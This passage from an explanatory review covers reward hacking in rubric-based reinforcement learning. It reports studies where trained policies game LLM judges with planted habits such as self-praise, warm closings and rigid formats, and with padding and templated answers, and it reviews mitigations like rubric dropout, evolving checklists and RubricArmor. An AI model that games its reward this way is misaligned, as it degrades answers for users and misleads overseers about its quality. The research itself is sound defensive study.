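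The checklist item discussed earlier requires an answer to state that plasma volume grows more than red cell mass in pregnancy. "This answer covers all the relevant physiology" might persuade a careless judge, but quoting it wouldn't support the item. The method is less useful for items about tone or conciseness, where no single line can prove that an answer passes. It also doesn't prevent irrelevant material that actually meets an item.

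### Planting a bias in the judge

Several research groups have seen policies exploit judges in these ways. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, list a number of papers that report length bias, self-praise or a flattering tone, among them Huang, Zhuang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors*. In ordinary training, it is hard to tell which of a judge's biases a policy is exploiting or when it started. Wang and colleagues therefore built CHERRL, a training set-up in which they choose the bias themselves:

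reward = clean score + 0.5 × bonus

One judge grades the answer against its checklist and gives a clean score between 0 and 1. A second judge looks for one chosen habit and gives a bonus of 1 if it finds it and 0 if it doesn't. An answer with a clean score of 0.6 and the habit therefore beats a perfect answer without the habit.

The researchers used GRPO to train Qwen3-4B, with Qwen3.5-27B as both judges. They planted four habits, one at a time, in an instruction-following task and in HealthBench's medical questions:

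- **Certain words:** forms of "empower" in the instruction-following task, and a closing that began "feel free" in medicine.
- **Tone:** a warm or reassuring closing phrase.
- **Format:** a rigid three-part structure.
- **Self-praise:** an explicit statement that the answer is good.

"Clean" means only that the score contains no planted bonus. The first judge may have its own biases, including one towards length. To check the judge, two of the paper's authors graded answers from 24 points in training, and their scores differed from the judge's by an average of 0.095. They used the same checklists as the judge, so this comparison can't reveal flaws in the checklists.

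### Dating the start of hacking

Reward hacking rarely begins at a single step, so Wang and colleagues combined two signals. The first is the average gap between the full reward and the clean score. Because the bonus adds 0.5 points, a gap of 0.10 means 20% of answers received it. The second is the share of answers showing the habit among those with a total reward of at least 0.99. They detected the habit with fixed text patterns instead of a judge. They smoothed both signals over five steps.

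They then tried three thresholds for the gap (0.08, 0.10 and 0.12) and four for the habit's frequency (15%, 20%, 25% and 30%). Each of the 12 combinations gives a possible start, the first step at which both signals reach their thresholds. The most common of these is the official start, and the earliest and latest give a range. For example, if the gap is 0.11 at step 200 and the habit appears in 27% of high-scoring answers, two of the gap thresholds and three of the frequency thresholds have been reached. Six of the 12 combinations therefore put the start at step 200 or earlier.

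The second signal partly follows from the first, because an answer with the habit needs a clean score of only 0.49 to reach 0.99, while an answer without it needs a nearly perfect one. The habit will therefore be more common among high-scoring answers than among answers in general. Neither signal measures whether the clean score has fallen, so the date marks when the policy began to earn the bonus regularly, which may be before the answers got worse.

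As a further check, five of the authors labelled the habit as absent, emerging or dominant in 120 answers from four of the runs, without knowing which stage of training each answer came from. All five agreed on 85 answers, and at least four agreed on 101.

### Why the policy found some habits sooner

The policy exploited the planted habit in six of the eight runs. The odds ratio in the last column measures how strongly the habit was associated with good answers in the first 60 steps, before any hacking began.

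| Task | Habit | Start of hacking | Range | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | Tone | step 68 | 68–79 | 1.02 |
| Medicine | Certain words | step 91 | 91–95 | 0.91 |
| Instruction following | Certain words | step 116 | 115–161 | 1.09 |
| Instruction following | Format | step 301 | 301–443 | 0.86 |
| Medicine | Self-praise | step 460 | 460–466 | 0.57 |
| Instruction following | Self-praise | step 478 | 478–492 | 0.53 |

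The researchers counted an answer as good if its clean score was above 0.5, and calculated

odds ratio = odds of the habit among good answers / odds of the habit among other answers

Suppose 10 of 100 good answers contain self-praise, as do 17 of 100 other answers. The odds of self-praise are 10/90 for the good answers and 17/83 for the others, which gives an odds ratio of 0.54. A ratio of 1 would mean no connection, so 0.54 means that self-praise is associated with worse answers.

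Within each task, the policy exploited the habits exactly in order of their odds ratios. Wang and colleagues suggest that this happens because training rewards an answer as a whole. If good answers often end with "feel free to ask", the clean score reinforces that ending along with the good content, and the policy then receives the bonus more often. Self-praise tended to appear in worse answers, so the clean score discouraged it.

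With only six runs, other explanations are possible. The odds ratio doesn't measure how common a habit was at the start, and GRPO can reinforce a habit only if it sometimes appears in the policy's answers. A habit found in one answer in ten will show up in 57% of groups of eight, while one found in one answer in a thousand will show up in fewer than 1%. A rare habit would therefore take longer to discover whatever its odds ratio, and that ratio would be estimated less reliably.

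Hacking also began earlier when the bonus was larger. In the medical run that rewarded certain words, it began at step 133 with a bonus of 0.3, step 91 with 0.5 and step 70 with 1.0. For the three-part format in instruction following, it began at steps 316, 301 and 262 with the same bonuses.

Once hacking had started, the frequency of most habits rose by at least 40% within 100 steps. The three-part format spread much more slowly, taking about 140 steps to go from 20% of answers to 30%, whatever the size of the bonus. A policy can discover a bonus and still take a long time to learn to earn it reliably. When the researchers asked Qwen3-4B to produce each habit, it succeeded in 100% of attempts for certain words, 98.7% for tone and 95% for self-praise, but only 66% for the format.

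Exploiting the bonus made the policies worse at the tasks they had trained on. IFBench, in the first column, tests instruction following.

| Planted habit | IFBench | HealthBench |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 31.7 | 42.8 |
| None | 33.3 | 47.4 |
| Certain words | 27.3 | 44.4 |
| Format | 27.3 | no hacking |
| Tone | no hacking | 43.2 |
| Self-praise | 23.7 | 36.1 |

Self-praise took longest to emerge but did the most harm, leaving the policy well below its starting score on both tests. On Arena-Hard, however, the self-praising policy from the instruction-following task scored 10.5, compared with 8.5 for the one trained without a planted habit. Wang and colleagues suspect that Arena-Hard's judge gave higher scores for some of the habits the policies had learned.

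### The two runs without hacking

The policy didn't exploit the bonus for tone in instruction following or the bonus for format in medicine. In both runs, the full reward and the clean score stayed close throughout training. Wang and colleagues think the habits were too rare in those tasks for the policy to discover in the time available.

Tone is the more informative case because, in medicine, the policy exploited it sooner than any other habit. The habit can't have been too hard to write, since Qwen3-4B produced it almost every time when asked. A warm closing is natural after advice to a worried patient but out of place after a list that has to follow six formatting rules. This difference fits the researchers' explanation, but they didn't test that explanation, for example by training longer or starting from a policy that already used the habit occasionally.

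These two runs don't show that the judge's bias was harmless. It was present from the first step, and the policy might have learned to exploit it in a longer run or with different prompts. A developer who saw no hacking in a short run could wrongly conclude that the judge was sound.

### What this suggests about length

CHERRL didn't include a bonus for length, so any conclusion about length drawn from it is an inference. If the researchers' explanation is right, a policy should discover a length bonus early, because longer answers already tend to meet more checklist items, as they did in Mahmoud and colleagues' medical run and Lin's exam study. The odds ratio for length would then probably be above 1, whereas the ratios for self-praise were close to 0.5.

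Answers to the same prompt nearly always differ in length, so almost every GRPO group gives the policy a chance to learn that longer answers score higher. By contrast, it can't learn that a particular phrase raises the score until it happens to write that phrase. Writing more is also easy, at least until the answer reaches the maximum length.

The connection between length and good answers would also make it hard to tell when length hacking starts. The clean score shouldn't rise when a policy begins to praise itself, but it may rise when the policy writes longer answers, because some of the added text is useful and the clean judge may give longer answers higher scores. The gap between the two scores would then understate how much padding the policy had learned to add.

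CHERRL's runs may include unplanned growth in length. Wang and colleagues asked several language-model agents to identify when hacking began from training logs, without access to the clean score or the planted bonus. The best agent chose a step inside the range in four of the six runs and missed by five and six steps in the other two. A weaker agent, which used a Claude Haiku model, placed the start of the medical self-praise run at step 158, about 300 steps too early, and gave "length_inflation" as the cause. The researchers scored this as that agent's worst error. The label isn't a measurement of length, but the answers may in fact have started getting longer before the policy learned to praise them.

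## Changing the checklist during training

Most checklists stay the same throughout training, which gives the model time to find their weak items. Some items, such as "uses clear language", also appear in the checklists for many different prompts, so one stock way of satisfying them earns reward repeatedly. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) therefore removed a random part of each checklist from the reward at every training step. This slowed the decline in answer quality but didn't stop it.

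### The run without dropout

The researchers used GRPO to train Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters on medical and science checklists from RubricHub, the collection Mahmoud and colleagues had used. GPT-4o-mini supplied the reward. Every 20 training steps, GPT-4o-mini and a reference judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, both graded the model's answers to questions outside the training set, taken from HealthBench-Hard for medicine and ResearchQA for science. Claude cost about 20 times as much as GPT-4o-mini, which made it too expensive to grade every training answer.

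When the 8-billion-parameter model trained on complete medical checklists, both judges' scores rose at first. The reference judge's score peaked at 31.2% near step 240 and then fell, while the training judge's score rose to 72%. The gap between the two scores grew from 29 points to 44. In science, the reference judge's score fell from a peak of 67.5% to about 46% at step 600.

The late answers suggest that the decline in the reference judge's curve was real. They consisted largely of repeated headers and placeholder lists, which satisfied items about structure but gave the reader very little information. In science, every late answer ran until it hit the length limit. If the judge were simply too strict by a constant amount, its whole curve would be lower, but it wouldn't turn down while the other curve rose. A bias that grew as the answers changed could produce that pattern, for instance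 if the judge scored long answers too low.

### Scoring part of the checklist

With dropout, the reward becomes

reward = sum of (m × w × s) / sum of (m × w)

Here w is an item's weight, s is 1 if the judge credits the item and 0 if it doesn't, and m is 1 if the item is kept and 0 if it is dropped. In the main runs, the researchers dropped about 30% or 50% of the items, always keeping at least three. They drew a new selection at each step and used the full checklist for evaluation. Dropout requires no extra grading because the judge already grades all the items in one call.

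All 16 answers to a prompt are scored on the same items. Otherwise, two identical answers could earn different rewards because they were scored on different items, and GRPO would treat that as a difference in quality.

An invented example shows why randomly dropping checklist items might make a template earn reward less reliably. Suppose answer C opens with a stock bulleted summary that satisfies one generic item with a weight of 5, while answer D satisfies five items about the substance of the question, each with a weight of 1. On the full checklist, both score 5 points more than an answer that meets none of these items. If each item independently has a 50% chance of being dropped at each step, both leads average 2.5 points. But C loses its entire lead in half the steps on average, while D loses its entire lead in only one step in 32.

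With f for the chance of dropping an item, and δ for the difference between two answers' verdicts on it,

variance of the lead = f × (1 − f) × sum of (w × δ)²

The standard deviation is 2.5 points for C and about 1.1 for D. A noisier reward is harder to learn from, so the policy should learn C's template more slowly than D's broader improvement. Yang, Guo and colleagues call this a "motivating intuition" and don't claim to have shown that it is the mechanism.

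There are two reasons to doubt this. The selection of items differs from prompt to prompt, so a template that works on every prompt in a batch still earns reward on about half of them at every step. Much of the noise should therefore cancel out for the templates that dropout is supposed to discourage. The main comparison also covers only about 1.3 passes through the training questions, so the same question rarely appeared with a different selection.

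Dropout also can't repair a checklist that favours padding overall. In the earlier ten-item example, the padded answer B beat answer A by 0.6 to 0.4 because it mentioned three more subjects and did worse than A only on the item against irrelevant text. If dropout keeps five items at random, B still wins 68% of the time, ties 26% and loses 6%, and its average lead remains 0.2.

### Items that repeat each other

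Dropping one item makes little difference if another item requires the same thing. One RubricHub question is about the typical age range for nursemaid's elbow, a partial dislocation common in small children. Three of the 16 items on its checklist concern the upper age limit. They require the answer to state that the injury is much less common after age 5 and very rare after 7, to explain the decline after 5, and to give both ages again in a separate section titled "Upper Age Limit".

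If each of these items has a 50% chance of being dropped, all three disappear only 12.5% of the time (0.5³). The rest of the time, at least one still rewards text about the upper age limit. The researchers therefore also tested Block Dropout, which groups items with similar wording before training and keeps or drops each group as a unit. All three items then disappear about half the time.

Neither kind of dropout can fix a checklist that asks for more than the user wanted, as this one does. The user wanted an age range, which takes one sentence. The checklist also asks for a numbered list of at least three anatomical factors, the exact phrase "ligament laxity", and two medical names for the injury, each used twice. Only two of the 16 items favour a brief, focused answer. Block Dropout groups these two because their wording is similar, so it removes both about half the time. Dropping eight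 items at random would remove both only 23% of the time.

### What dropout improved

The table gives the reference judge's scores for the 8-billion-parameter model. The later columns are averages over steps 400 to 600.

| Items dropped | Medicine, peak | Medicine, later | Science, peak | Science, later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2% | 28.2% | 67.5% | 50.4% |
| About 30% | 30.9% | 29.2% | 69.4% | 56.8% |
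| About 50% | 31.5% | 30.1% | 69.8% | 57.4% |

Dropping half the items raised the later scores by 2.0 points in medicine (before rounding) and 7.0 in science. The training judge also gave less false credit. In science, the share of items it credited and the reference judge rejected fell from 37.3% to 29.5%. Scores improved more on items that required real content. The policy met 55.9% of ResearchQA's items that required a comparison, compared with 41.9% without dropout, while scores for communication in medicine hardly changed.

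However, most of the decline remained with 50% dropout. By step 600, the science score had fallen 16.4 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 points without dropout. Stopping the run without dropout at its peak would have given a better science model than training to step 600 with dropout, although a developer would need a reference judge to find that peak.

The medical gain could be due to chance. The researchers trained nearly every combination only once, but they ran 50% dropout twice on the 4-billion-parameter medical model. The two runs averaged 26.2% and 23.1%, compared with 23.2% without dropout. The three-point difference between them is larger than the two-point gain at 8 billion parameters. The seven-point science gain is more convincing.

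At the largest size, Block Dropout beat ordinary dropout by another 0.8 points in medicine and 1.5 in science. It also scored higher at both smaller sizes, but the comparison for the 4-billion-parameter medical model uses the weaker of the two ordinary dropout runs. The stronger one beat both Block Dropout runs, which averaged 25.1% and 25.9%.

The researchers didn't report answer lengths for the dropout runs, so it isn't clear how much padding dropout prevented. They did measure entropy, which is higher when a policy's next token is less predictable. In science, entropy averaged 0.295 without dropout and 0.347 with it. This fits their observation that answers relied less on one template with dropout, but varied answers can still be far too long.

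### Giving more weight to the items that separate answers

Another option is to keep every item and change the weights. A method called POW3R gives more weight to items where the judge's verdicts vary most within a group of answers. These items seem the most informative, because an item that all the answers pass or all fail gives GRPO no basis for rewarding one answer over another.

In the medical test, this did worse than leaving the checklist alone. The reference judge's later scores averaged 27.0%, compared with 28.2% for ordinary training, and the share of wrongly credited items rose from 40.4% to 42.2%. Yang, Guo and colleagues suggest that the extra weight may go to the items the policy is just learning to exploit. Verdicts on an item vary most when half the answers in a group use a new trick that it rewards.

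This was a single run, and the 1.2-point loss is smaller than the difference between the two repeated runs. The researchers also used a simplified version of POW3R that recalculated the weights from each new group of answers instead of smoothing them over time. The result is a reason for caution about reweighting but doesn't show that the method generally fails.

### Writing new items as the policy changes

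Dropout and reweighting can't add a requirement that the checklist lacks. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks how to test for carbon dioxide. The checklist awards 9 points for mentioning that limewater turns milky. Two answers mention this and earn full marks. One adds that the reaction is specific to carbon dioxide, while the other adds that the milky substance dissolves slightly in acid, which the user doesn't need to know.

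Their method looks for such differences during training by having OpenAI's o3-mini compare eight pairs of answers to a prompt at each step. In each pair, one answer comes from the current policy and the other from either the starting model or the policy one step earlier. The instructions tell o3-mini to find differences that the checklist doesn't cover, watch for reward hacking, and write weighted items based only on the answers it is given. After merging duplicates, the method adds about eight items to a list written by people.

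Rezaei and colleagues proved that the error in the training update is at most proportional to the total weight of the items missing from the checklist. This result supports adding items only if they describe what users want. The proof doesn't cover the harm from adding bad ones.

They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO and tested it on AlpacaEval, among other benchmarks.

| Reward | Plain win rate | Win rate with length equal |
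|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 30.0% | 28.2% |
| One overall rating | 42.2% | 26.9% |
| Human-written checklist | 46.4% | 28.0% |
| Same checklist with RLCF's universal requirement | 44.4% | 30.3% |
| Same checklist with new items, previous step as comparison | 55.0% | 30.4% |
| Same checklist with new items, starting model as comparison | 54.0% | 31.5% |

Training with the fixed human-written checklist raised the plain win rate on AlpacaEval by 16.4 points, but the gain disappeared when length was held equal. Introducing new items during training raised the plain rate much further, but raised the length-corrected rate only two to three points above the starting model's. These results suggest that answers grew longer in both cases and that most of the apparent gain came with the extra length. Rezaei and colleagues didn't report answer lengths or measure padding directly.

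The universal requirement, a single fixed item, scored almost as well on the corrected measure as the new items did when the comparison was with the previous step. But the new items did better on Arena-Hard, scoring 55.7% and 56.5% against 53.8% for the universal requirement. They also raised accuracy on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions, from 36.2% with the human-written checklist to as much as 38.1%. Padding can't earn marks on those questions, so it can't explain all of the improvement.

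Some of the new items target padding, such as one that requires an answer to avoid "over-specification and over-enumeration", but others require more material. For a chemistry question about making a compound cheaply and identifying the hazards, the method added 13 items, including ones about monitoring the reaction, purifying the product and scaling up production. Only one of the 13 required a concise answer, and it was worth 3 of the 43 added points.

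The choice of comparison model should matter for padding. If the policy pads a little more at each step, its answers will look much like those from one step earlier, and o3-mini may not flag the padding. Comparing them with the starting model's answers shows the accumulated growth. Using the starting model for comparison did give a length-controlled win rate 1.1 points higher, but that difference could easily be chance.

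*DR Tulu* (Shao, Asai and colleagues, 2025) used a similar method to train an 8-billion-parameter model that searches the web and writes research reports. Before training, GPT-4.1-mini wrote a checklist for each question using search results. During training, GPT-4.1 compared eight reports on the same question and added positive items for useful differences and negative ones for faults. For example, a negative item could penalise copying retrieved text word for word to improve the citation score. The researchers kept the original items and up to five of the new ones, choosing those on which the reports' scores varied most.

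This selection rule resembles POW3R's, yet training with the new items beat training with the fixed search-based lists by up to 2 points, averaged over three benchmarks. One possible reason is that DR Tulu replaces items as the policy changes, whereas POW3R only reweights the same list. But if every report is equally padded, a new item against padding gives them all the same score, so the method discards it.

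In one small experiment, adding a checklist item did reduce irrelevant text. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B on a single request, for a survey of retrieval-augmented generation (a way of letting language models look things up). The initial checklist had one item, which required the answer to mention the first paper on the subject. Some answers contained useless Python code. In the run with evolving items, GPT-4.1 added an item against irrelevant code, and code became rarer than in a run with only the initial item. The code wasn't strictly padding, because the initial item didn't reward it. Suppressing text that does earn reward would be a harder test.

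Shao and colleagues also came closer than the other groups to measuring padding in the finished model. On a benchmark of scientific questions, the model's "answer precision" rose from 91.0% before reinforcement learning to 98.8% after it. *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026) describes what appears to be the same measure as the share of paragraphs that directly address the question, as judged by a language model. If so, the share of paragraphs that did not directly address the question fell from 9% to about 1%.

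This is encouraging, but the measure would miss repetition and needless detail within a relevant paragraph. The researchers also didn't report answer precision after training with fixed checklists, so the result may not be due to the evolving items. Final answers were less than a third as long as those from OpenAI's Deep Research, but the researchers didn't report whether reinforcement learning changed their length.

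Letting the checklist and the policy change together creates new risks. In *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, Shan and Shao (2026) warn of feedback loops, drifting criteria and dependence on the evaluator. For example, if the model that writes the items wrongly treats extra detail as quality, it may write items that require more detail each time the policy adds some.

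### Looking for defects before training

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Armor*, tried to repair each checklist before the policy could exploit it. Their method, RubricArmor, has five steps:

1. One language model writes a bad answer that is meant to pass every item.
2. A judge grades the answer against the checklist to see whether it does pass.
3. If it does, a quality judge that can't see the checklist decides whether the answer has a serious defect.
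4. Another model revises the checklist to catch the defect.
5. The method accepts the revision only if the bad answer now loses marks and a reviewer finds that the other valid items are intact.

The process repeats for up to seven rounds and stops early after three rounds without an accepted revision. In one example, the checklist for a question about the capital of France required only that the answer name Paris, so an answer that placed Paris in Asia passed. The revised checklist included the missing fact.

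Across nine sets of answer pairs, the repaired checklists identified the better answer 77.1% of the time, compared with 70.1% for checklists written directly from the prompt and 74.0% for the strongest competing method. On one benchmark, the repairs lengthened the average checklist only slightly, from 4.36 items to 4.66. Short lists could help against padding because they leave a policy fewer subjects to mention speculatively.

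The researchers then trained three policies with GRPO on checklists for 2,000 real user requests. RubricArmor did best in 13 of the 15 combinations of policy and measure. The table shows how much each policy gained over its starting model on AlpacaEval.

| Policy | Gain in plain win rate (points) | Gain with length equal (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 8.7 | 8.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 11.9 | 4.7 |
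| Qwen3-4B | 5.1 | 2.5 |

Correcting for length made no difference for the smallest policy but removed about half the gain or more for the two larger ones, so their answers probably grew longer. Yang, Zhang and colleagues consider the corrected win rates indirect evidence that RubricArmor reduces reward hacking. They didn't report answer lengths or count padded passages.

With the repaired lists, their 7-billion-parameter policy's communication score on HealthBench-Hard rose from 52.7 to 56.3. That score includes whether the length and detail of an answer suit the user. The four other ways of writing checklists changed it by no more than 1.5 points. This suggests that the repaired lists didn't produce the kind of bloated medical answers that Mahmoud and colleagues found, though the training requests were also different.

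RubricArmor's search may overlook ordinary padding. The quality judge has to confirm that a defect substantially harms the answer, and a correct but unnecessary paragraph may not meet that standard. An attack that added 20 such paragraphs might meet it, but a policy can learn to add them one at a time. The researchers describe RubricArmor as complementary to dropout and to checklists that change during training, but they didn't test it with either.
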